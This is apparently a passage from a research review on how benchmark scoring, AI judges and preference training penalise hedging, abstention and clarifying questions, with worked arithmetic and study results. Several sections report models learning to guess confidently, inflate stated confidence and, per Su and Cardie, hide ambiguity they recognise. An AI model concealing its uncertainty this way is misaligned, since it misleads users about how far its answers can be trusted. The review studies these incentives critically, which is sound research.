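EMBER's judges date from 2023 and 2024. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested some newer ones with 351 pairs of replies that people had ranked. A language model rewrote the better reply to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. The measure is the share of originally right verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting:

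| AI judge | Right verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% |

The stronger models of 2025 were thus much harder to sway than GPT-3.5-turbo, which appears in both tests. Prometheus, which did worst, is a small model fine-tuned for judging. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the better results to models that reason before answering, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but the standard version of Kimi K2 did slightly better than either.

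Because both replies changed at once, these figures don't show whether a judge was rewarding a confident tone or punishing doubt. The filtering probably also lowered the rates. Zhou, Huang and colleagues started with 500 pairs and kept those on which another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human ranking after the rewriting. This was meant to remove pairs in which the rewriting had changed which reply was better, but it would also have removed pairs in which the new tone had swayed Gemini, making judges that resemble Gemini look more robust than they are.

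In the same test, Skywork's Llama 8B reward model changed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts. That is surprisingly low, given that hedges had reduced its accuracy far more in Fein and colleagues' test. The type of reply probably explains much of the difference, because Zhou, Huang and colleagues used full replies to everyday requests, which differ in many ways besides tone.

Searches found no test of hedging for judges released in 2026. The closest study, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), tests five language models from that year, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for nine biases, such as those towards longer answers, fake citations and emotional tone. The models hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places, which had been one of the best-known faults of AI judges. This is a reason to expect smaller hedging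 penalties too, but the study did not measure them.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. If developers adopt these judges because they are cheaper, sensitivity to wording could return, even though the best language models are less sensitive to it.

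A judge with access to evidence can still be swayed by cues. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) describes a judge that checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It failed the work anyway because of a note, attributed to an expert, that something was wrong. The paper still cites EMBER for the claim that judges penalise uncertainty.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

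A program that grades against an answer key has none of these sensitivities. If it extracts "53" and compares that with the key, the surrounding words don't affect the grade, so a hedged correct answer gets full marks. The program treats "I don't know" differently.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. And p can't be zero for every possible answer, because at least one is in the answer key.

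When only correct answers earn points, guessing a stranger's birthday scores higher on average than saying "I don't know." A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing on 365 such questions earns about one point and produces about 364 false statements. Answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing but produces no false statements. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

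On an ordinary exam the effect is less absurd but matters more, because it changes rankings. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong on average, and scores 76. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, and a developer who trained on the same scoring would push the first model towards guessing.

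Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from influential 2025 leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" would therefore score below a fabricated but otherwise decent answer if the grader followed the instructions literally. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the wording and did not test the grader.

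Some tests reward abstention, such as AbstentionBench, which checks whether models decline questions that have no good answer. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised tests can make up for the many that penalise it. A developer has little reason to lose points on nine prominent benchmarks to gain them on one obscure one.

The paper's proof is about scores. To explain how models behave, it also has to assume that developers choose and train models to do well on such tests. That assumption is plausible, but the paper has no training experiment to support it. The proof also doesn't cover hedges. A model can say "I'm not sure, but it's 53" and still get the point if 53 is correct, so a strict answer key neither rewards nor penalizes the hedge.

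In practice the two kinds of grading overlap. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and three of those use them to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the one in the key, as 1.5 is to 3/2. Kalai and colleagues worry that such graders sometimes accept a wrong answer. EMBER's question-answering task, which uses the same kind of matching, shows that they may also reject a right answer because it is hedged. A benchmark with such a grader can therefore penalise hedging as well as the abstention its scoring rule already penalises.

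### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make a wrong answer cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that answers with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · c

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets c/(1 + c) equal to t and solves for the cost, which gives

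c = t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should say "I don't know". At 95% confidence, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8 points, so it should answer.

The threshold can sit anywhere from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

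| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the two models from the exam swap ranks. The model that abstained still has 70 points, while the model that guessed earns 76 for its right answers and loses 72 for its 24 wrong ones, leaving it with 4.

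Exams have long used penalties like this, including India's engineering entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the threshold, for example with an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident. Otherwise, models have no instructions on how cautious to be, and their ranking depends on an undisclosed penalty. Stating the threshold also lets testers ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the benchmarks that developers already care about, not only in new ones.

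The scheme works only as well as the model's estimate of its own chances. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%. At a threshold of 0.75, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. That is fair in a test, which should expose overconfidence. Training on this score could lead the model to abstain on that kind of question, though the reward doesn't include the true figure of 60%.

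Choosing the threshold t is harder, because one that suits a pub quiz is too low for questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching penalties to real harm would be impractical across all the uses of a general assistant. They consider a somewhat arbitrary threshold acceptable as long as the model is told what it is.

The rule also leaves out most of the ways people express doubt, because its only outcomes are right, wrong and "I don't know". A hedged wrong answer gets the same penalty as an unhedged one, although the hedge would have warned the user. Training rewards that apply statistical scoring rules to a model's stated confidence can distinguish the two. The three outcomes don't cover clarifying questions either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones and means landlines. A model that answers about mobiles has misunderstood, but the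 question and answer don't contain the information needed to mark it wrong.

### Rubrics with points for doubt

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses rubrics that reward expressed uncertainty. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which applied it to a medical assistant, each criterion in the rubric belongs to one of five categories. The accuracy category includes signalling uncertainty appropriately when the evidence is unclear or still changing, and the context awareness category includes asking clarifying questions when necessary. Under these criteria, a reply can score higher if it hedges on a medical question that researchers have not settled, or if it asks for a missing fact instead of assuming it.

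A rubric's weights determine how strong the incentive is. For example, a parent might ask how much of a medicine to give a feverish child, and a hypothetical rubric might give 5 points for asking the child's weight and 3 for stating a typical dose. A reply that only asks earns 5, one that only states a dose earns 3, and one that does both earns 8. Swapping the two weights reverses the incentive, so that the reply that only states a dose beats the one that only asks.

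Terms such as "appropriately" and "when necessary" keep a model from earning points by hedging everything, but the grader still has to know whether the evidence is unclear, which is the hard part. A criterion written for one conversation can settle this beforehand, for example by stating that the reply should mention that trials of a treatment have had conflicting results. The grader then only has to check whether the reply mentions this.

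Even that kind of check can be unreliable with a small judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of Qwen2.5-7B on 493 pairs of responses, in which one response was meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge got 37.7% of the pairs right and 17.8% backwards, and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest.

The judge credited 59.4% of the responses that satisfied the criterion and 39.6% of those that violated it, a difference of about 20 percentage points. Satisfying a 5-point criterion therefore earns a policy only about 1 point more, on average, than violating it. If the same hedge loses a point elsewhere in the rubric, perhaps because the judge rates the reply as less clear, the net gain from hedging is about zero.

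The criteria in that test were not specifically about uncertainty, and a 7-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by 2026 standards. A stronger judge would presumably lose less of the intended reward. A developer can measure how much a given judge loses in the same way, by having it grade pairs of replies that differ only in whether they express the doubt that the rubric asks for.

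## Why scoring a single reply works against clarifying questions

A parent who asks how much medicine to give a feverish child will get a better answer if the assistant first asks the child's weight. But the assistant can only give the right dose after the parent replies. Anyone scoring just the assistant's first reply has to compare a question, which contains no dosing information, with an answer that looks complete but may rest on a wrong guess about the child.

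Zhang and colleagues suspect that chat models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters normally rank candidates for the next reply without seeing how the conversation would continue after each one. This makes it hard to tell whether a question is useful, and may lead raters to prefer what the paper calls "complete but presumptuous answers". Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *STaR-GATE* that training with preference optimisation rewards good single replies, so models learn to answer from the first prompt alone.

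### A worked example

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give "Who played Annie?" as an example of an ambiguous question, because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Suppose that 50% of the people who ask it mean the 1982 version, 30% the 2014 one and 20% the 1999 one (these shares are invented). An assistant that answers for 1982 straight away satisfies half of them. One that asks "Which version?" satisfies 90%, if we allow for some users who give up or reply unclearly, but it costs everyone an extra turn. Call that cost c, measured on the same scale as success. The expected values are then

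answering at once: 0.5

asking first: 0.9 − c

Asking is better as long as c is below 0.4. At 0.4, an extra turn is as bad for the user as a 40-percentage-point drop in the chance of getting the right answer, which seems to overstate the burden of typing "the 2014 one". In general, the cut-off is the success rate after asking minus the probability of the most likely reading. If 85% of users meant the 1982 version, the cut-off would fall to 0.05, and even a slight annoyance would make asking the worse choice.

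A score for the next reply alone gives a very different picture:

| Basis for the score | Direct answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, with a turn cost of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Next reply only, raters' readings as varied as users' | 0.5 | 0 |
| Next reply only, every rater assumes the 1982 version | 1 | 0 |

The single-turn rows give credit only for an answer that the rater would accept. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it loses even if an extra turn carries no penalty. The last row may be the most realistic for an AI judge. A judge that always takes "Annie" to mean the 1982 film will mark the direct answer correct every time, and its verdicts won't show that half the users wanted something else.

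A real rater who notices the ambiguity can imagine the rest of the conversation and credit the question for where it leads, and a reward model trained on such rankings would learn to do the same. Scoring one reply at a time is therefore harmful only if the rankings don't account for what happens next. A rubric that awards points for asking the child's weight, as HealthBench's criteria can, works because its author has already thought the conversation through. Raters who have to do this themselves must estimate how users' intentions vary, whether the question would distinguish between them and, with little to go on, whether the model would make good use of the answer.

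A third option is to name all three actresses. That serves every user in a single turn, so a single-turn score can reflect its value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that listing several answers may be more appropriate when a question has only a few readings. Clarifying questions matter more when the possible answers are too long or too numerous to list. One example, from Andukuri and colleagues, is a request for a pasta recipe, where the right reply depends on the user's diet, favourite sauces and preferred cooking methods.

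### What an extra turn costs

A model also has to ask at the right moments. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested this in dialogues where a phrase could refer to more than one thing. Without special training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 79.2% when it always answered directly, and its average reward fell from 0.584 to 0.486, so a low score for its questions would have been fair.

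Scoring only whether the user eventually gets the right answer makes the opposite mistake from single-turn scoring, because it deducts nothing for asking questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn clarification, Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 identified what the user meant reasonably often but earned much lower rewards because of high costs or penalties. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned strong rewards with few costs or penalties. An earlier study, *CLAM* (2022), used an accuracy score that penalized models for asking for clarification when the user's question was already clear.

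No single penalty for asking questions suits every situation, since a driver giving voice commands will tolerate fewer questions than someone planning a wedding. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) therefore trained a model under a range of penalties, and its average reward rose at every setting. Before training, the model tended to overuse both clarifying questions and lists of several answers. To correct single-turn scoring, the reward should therefore count what happens after a question, including the user's time, which a flat bonus for asking wouldn't do.

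### Labels based on the next answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to make preference labels account for what follows a clarifying question. In their scheme, which they call double-turn preferences, an annotator answers each candidate question, reads the model's next reply and only then judges whether the exchange met the request. Several annotators do this for each prompt because different people may mean different things by it.

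The study simulated the annotators. It used questions typed into Google, for which earlier datasets had recorded several acceptable answers, and treated each recorded answer as a user who wanted it. The labelling then had four steps:

1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions. In the version that learns when to ask, there is also one direct answer.
2. For each question and each simulated user, a second model that knows the answer the user wants writes the user's reply.
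3. An answering model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
4. Each candidate receives the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they wanted. Higher shares win, and a tie between a question and a direct answer goes to the direct answer.

Using success rates matters because a simple vote could still go against a useful question. In the Annie example, the half of users who meant the 1982 version would prefer an immediate answer, while 90% of the other half would prefer the question. The direct answer would win that vote 50 to 45, even though it satisfies only half of all users and the question satisfies 90%. This is because a vote counts saving a little time as much as getting a right answer instead of a wrong one.

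The tie rule works like a small penalty for the extra turn a question adds. With five simulated users, the shares of users satisfied can differ only in steps of 0.2, so a question wins if it satisfies just one more user than the direct answer. The penalty is therefore above zero but below 0.2. This is enough to discourage pointless questions, but a developer who thought the penalty should be 0.3 would want a larger margin.

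Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, and tested them on 1,960 questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Of these, 788 had one answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. They scored the models using F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the expected answers it found. If a model asked a clarifying question first, its answer also had to be the one that particular user wanted.

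The models in the main comparison were first fine-tuned to ask a question every time, then trained with DPO on rankings of their own candidate questions. One set of rankings came from Starling, a public reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other came from the double-turn procedure. The last row below is for the separate models that could choose between asking and answering.

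| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn rankings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn rankings | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn rankings beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The single-turn reward model was unreliable, raising F1 by 2.4 points with Llama 2 and 0.7 with Gemma but lowering it by 0.6 with Llama 3. This would make sense if a question's value is hard to judge from its wording.

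The value of a clarifying question also depends on what the model does with the user's reply. Zhang and colleagues normally used one model to ask questions and another to answer afterwards. When a single model did both, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

### Where the gain came from

The reward model in this experiment only ranked questions against other questions. The results suggest that single-turn scores are poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. The hypothesis about raters concerns how questions compare with direct answers, and the experiment did not test whether single-turn scores rank questions lower.

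The double-turn procedure also used the reference answers, while Starling's rankings were based only on the text of the prompt and the question, so some of the 4.4 to 5.6 points may come from that extra information. Zhang and colleagues also tested rankings based on how probable the right answers became after the user's reply, which used the reference answers too. These beat the single-turn rankings with Llama 3 and Gemma but scored 1.1 points lower with Llama 2, so taking the user's reply into account doesn't guarantee an improvement.

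Double-turn rankings beat single-turn ones by 6.7 to 7.3 points on the unambiguous questions but by only 2.5 to 5.0 on the ambiguous ones. This is surprising, because if the benefit came from sorting out what users meant, it should have been greatest on the ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues take the result to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear.

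The gain may instead have come from hints given by the simulated users. Unlike most people who ask a factual question, these users already know the answer. The test discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still narrow the possibilities by mentioning a date or a place. Training on these outcomes might then favour questions that draw out hints, which would be much less useful to a real person. The study does not measure how much of the gain came from hints.

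### Learning when to ask

The models that could choose between asking and answering bear more directly on the original hypothesis, because their training ranked questions against direct answers. Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement over existing methods in how accurately the models decide when to ask. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 61.9% on a measure of whether it did so when the question was unambiguous and its answer would have been right. Choosing at random at the same rate scored 55.4%, a prompted model 60.1% and a separately trained classifier 57.7%.

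However, the Llama 2 version matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. Labelling every question ambiguous would have scored 59.8%, since that share of the test set was ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that the human labels are the wrong target. Asking about an ambiguous question is pointless if the model can't use the user's reply, and their method's F1 was slightly higher than the classifier's (24.3 against 23.9) even though the classifier matched the labels better.

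The F1 scores give stronger grounds for doubt. A developer could randomly send each request either to the model that always answers or to the one that always asks, with the odds set to match the average number of turns taken by the models trained to choose when to ask. This would score about 27.7 with Llama 2, 31.5 with Llama 3 and 28.9 with Gemma. The trained models scored 2 to 4 points lower. They may have written worse questions as well as choosing imperfectly when to ask them, so the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that double-turn labels teach good judgement about asking.

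### Questions in human preference data

Researchers can also look for a bias against questions in the data that reward models learn from. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes the difference between two replies using a few features from a list of 32. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much a reply's chance of being chosen changed with the feature. The regression held length constant, which matters because a question is usually much shorter than an answer.

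In HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 percentage points more often. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting was associated with a 14-point drop in win rate. If the win rates are centred on 50%, these differences correspond to score gaps of about 0.14 and 0.28 under the Bradley–Terry formula, so raters seem to dislike clarifying questions about half as much as they dislike uncertainty or deflection.

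The complete lists of features are much less consistent:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user why | +4 | 8% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving substance | +3 | 9% |
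| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | 27% |
| LMArena | Answers immediately without asking | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Asks, or adds context or caveats, before answering | −4 | 11% |
| Reddit | Gives concise advice without asking | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Tulu 3 | Asks when information is missing | +4 | 11% |

In LMArena, where the public votes between two chatbots' replies, asking a clarifying question and answering without asking both have negative figures. Only 7 of that dataset's 22 features had a statistically significant relationship with people's choices, so small figures like these may be noise. Reddit's +31 covers several qualities, because those replies were also concise and direct. The same users also seem to have liked follow-up questions.

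One explanation for the mixed results is that raters care what kind of question the assistant asks. A generic "tell me more" shifts work onto the user, while "how much does she weigh?" shows that the assistant has understood the problem. There is a hint of this distinction in the HH-RLHF figures, where raters also favoured replies with specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, by 6 points.

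The analysis cannot show whether a question was needed, because Movva and colleagues built their features from the replies alone. They left out the prompts because adding them did not consistently improve predictions. The 7-point preference for direct advice could be reasonable if most of the prompts were clear. They still list it among the features that training might exploit, since a model could learn to avoid all uncertainty when the raters only wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible.

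In the same datasets, preferences against expressed uncertainty are far more consistent than preferences about clarifying questions. Expressing uncertainty instead of answering was associated with a drop of 10 points in PRISM, and cautious, noncommittal framing with a drop of 21 in LMArena. Reddit users preferred definitive answers by 8 points. There are exceptions, such as PRISM raters' dislike of definitive opinions.

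### The missing comparison

The evidence on hedges also includes controlled experiments on reward models and AI judges. No published experiment appears to have tested clarifying questions in the same way, by having a reward model or judge score a question against a direct answer on prompts known to be ambiguous. The case that single-turn scoring penalizes questions is therefore considerably weaker than the case that hedges are penalized. It rests mainly on the arithmetic, with some support from Zhang and colleagues' rankings and from parts of the preference data.

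The experiment is harder to design because turning an answer into a question changes its content. Questions and answers also differ in length and detail, which affect scores on their own. But a useful version would take little work, because Zhang and colleagues already had ambiguous requests, candidate questions, direct answers and a single-turn reward model. Scoring the direct answers with that model and comparing the results with the double-turn success rates would show how often it preferred an answer that served fewer users. Including unambiguous requests would show whether it penalised needless questions more than useful ones.

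Without such a test, researchers have looked for clues in models' behaviour. Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models given relevant Wikipedia passages sought clarification even less often. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but have learned to hide it because revealing it did not earn high rewards.

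However, they did not measure any rewards, and the gap has other possible causes. The prompt asked for an answer, which discourages questions. Most of the models were also worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their apparent ability to detect ambiguity was a tendency to label any question ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and flagged only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions, so missed ambiguity could explain much of its failure to ask.

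Answer-key grading could also produce this behaviour without any short-sighted raters. A clarifying question matches no reference answer, so, like "I don't know", it scores lower on average than a guess. Preference training probably contributes too, since *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that acts such as clarification were less frequent after preference optimisation than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

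## What training against these scores does to a model

How much an uncertainty penalty changes a policy depends on the penalty's size and on β, which sets how strongly training discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. When β is low, even a small uncertainty penalty can remove nearly all hedging.

### How a small penalty grows

The policy maximises its average score minus β times the KL divergence. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another no longer helps. This requires r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to have the same value for every reply, and solving for π gives

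π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Now compare two replies that give the same answer, one of them hedged and scoring d points lower. Training multiplies the odds of the hedged reply against the plain one by

exp(−d/β)

Suppose a policy hedges 40% of its answers before this step, so the odds of hedging are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If d is 1 and β is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(−2), or 0.135, which lowers them to 0.09. The policy then hedges about 8% of its answers.

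The table gives the share of answers hedged after training for other values, always starting from 40%:

| Raters who prefer the plain reply | Score gap d | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 37% | 34% | 17% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 31% | 23% | 1% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 20% | 8% | less than 0.01% |

The first column assumes the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly. In the second row, raters pick the plain reply 60% of the time, so their odds of picking the hedged one are 2 to 3. At β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of hedging by 2/3. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by (2/3)^10, or about 0.017, so hedges almost disappear even though raters preferred them 40% of the time.

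The same arithmetic holds for DPO, because rearranging the formula above gives the score that a DPO policy implies. In both methods only the ratio d/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

These figures describe the best possible policy under each setting. A real training run stops well before reaching that policy, and replies differ in many ways besides hedging, so the formula is more useful for showing how sensitive hedging is to β than for predicting how often a trained model will hedge.

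### When hedging would survive

A fixed penalty makes hedges rarer but not less informative. Suppose a policy hedges 70% of its low-confidence answers and 10% of its high-confidence ones. With d = 1 and β = 0.5, these shares fall to 24% and 1.5%. A hedge is then a stronger sign of low confidence than before, but about three-quarters of the low-confidence answers carry no warning.

A reward model that recognised errors could avoid this. If a hedge loses a points on a right answer and gains b on a wrong one, it pays, as before, only when the policy's chance of being right, p, is below b/(a + b). If the policy can tell right answers from wrong ones only by its own confidence, the average change in score takes the place of −d, and training multiplies the odds of hedging by

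exp(((1 − p) · b − p · a)/β)

Here is the share of answers hedged after training when a = 1 and β = 0.5, again starting from 40% at every level of confidence:

| Chance of being right | Hedged if b = 3 | Hedged if b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 9% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 13% |
| 20% | 98% | 17% |

With b = 3, the policy learns to hedge when its confidence is below 75% and to answer plainly otherwise. With b = −0.5, it hedges less than it did before training at every confidence level, and usually gives no warning even when an answer has only a 20% chance of being right. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested mostly scored hedged wrong answers below direct wrong answers, as in the b = −0.5 case.

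### Hedges in words

Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing models from different stages of training. They tested three GPT-3 models from OpenAI: a base model (davinci), one with supervised fine-tuning (text-davinci-002) and one with RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions. All the models answered exam questions, usually with instructions to show how certain they were. The base and supervised fine-tuned models produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF models did the reverse.

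Only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from fine-tuning, because the Llama 2 chat models had gone through both. OpenAI may also have changed other things between its two later models. Six of the nine chat and instruction models in the main part of the study used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 chat model used more hedges despite having undergone RLHF.

An earlier and better-known result is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training and clearly less well afterwards. The odds formula may partly explain this. If the reward model scores one answer above another, training also multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer, so a policy that gave it a 70% probability may end up giving it 95%. But users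 don't see these probabilities, and a model can still hedge in sensible places when they are distorted.

### Stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested the confidence that models express to users. They first asked four public models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave varied ratings, while their counterparts trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones.

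They then trained models themselves, which allows a much cleaner comparison. They started from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained them on 20,480 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. In one run, no added instruction asked for a confidence rating. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts had an instruction that did, and the ordinary reward model scored those replies with their ratings included. Each model then answered six sets of questions, both directly and with step-by-step reasoning, for twelve tests in total.

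The results for Llama 3, averaged over the twelve tests, were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 0.387 | 93.6% | 0.56 |
| PPO without confidence ratings | 59.2% | 0.355 | 94.7% | 0.56 |
| PPO with confidence ratings scored | 58.8% | 0.403 | 99.2% | 0.52 |

The confidence column is an estimate, made by adding each model's published ECE to its published accuracy. The sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every band, and is slightly too high if it is underconfident in some.

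In Leng and colleagues' figures for Llama 3, PPO without ratings gave a lower ECE than fine-tuning alone in nine of the twelve tests, although they write that it made calibration worse. The model did not become less confident, however. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while its estimated confidence went from 98.5% to 99.6%. A lower ECE after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to express doubt.

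The bias is much clearer in the run where the reward model scored the ratings. The estimated confidence rose in all twelve tests. The ECE rose in nine of them, even though accuracy was higher on average than before PPO. The ratings had carried little information about whether answers were correct, and they lost most of it. On science questions answered directly, the AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

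Mistral 7B shifted in the same direction, but usually by less than three points of estimated confidence. A comparison of Mistral models before and after DPO was inconclusive, with ECE rising in six tests and falling in six. The size of the effect evidently varies a good deal with the model and training set-up, even among models of similar size.

The difference between the two Llama 3 runs makes sense if a score can only shape behaviour that appears in the scored replies. A policy that never states its confidence during training gets no reward for exaggerating it. This also limits how far the result applies to ordinary chat, where users rarely ask for a rating out of ten but the model can hedge in words in any reply.

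### Questions to the user

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, by Shaikh and colleagues, measured how often models check that they have understood the person they are talking to. The data were 300 conversations in which one person taught, counselled or tried to persuade another. At each of the expert's turns, a model received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then looked for three kinds of "grounding act" in the message:

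- a clarification, which checks what the other person meant
- a follow-up question, which asks for more information
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see", with nothing else in the message.

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain such an act. In the emotional-support conversations, 3.05% of the human messages were clarifications and none of the model's were. Because this compares the model only with people, it can't show which stage of training caused the gap.

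To find out, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. These are the shares of messages in the emotional-support conversations that contained each act:

| Model | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
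| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.05% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.47% |
| Mistral, after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.93% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.24% |
| Llama, after DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.11% |
| Llama, after PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.58% |

Follow-up questions fell by a fifth to a quarter in all three cases. But acknowledgements rose so much in the Mistral model that it produced more grounding acts in total after DPO than before. Clarifications changed little, and they were so rare that even a doubling, as in the Mistral model, could be chance. The paper's conclusion that preference optimisation reduces grounding acts whatever the model or method is therefore too strong. The drop in follow-up questions is the change that matters most for assistants, because asking how much a feverish child weighs would count as a follow-up under these definitions.

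The paper has firmer evidence about timing. Shaikh and colleagues saved ten versions of the Mistral model during DPO and measured how often each one used a grounding act at the same points as the human expert. Agreement fell as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts, so a model that acknowledges people more often may still do so at the wrong moments.

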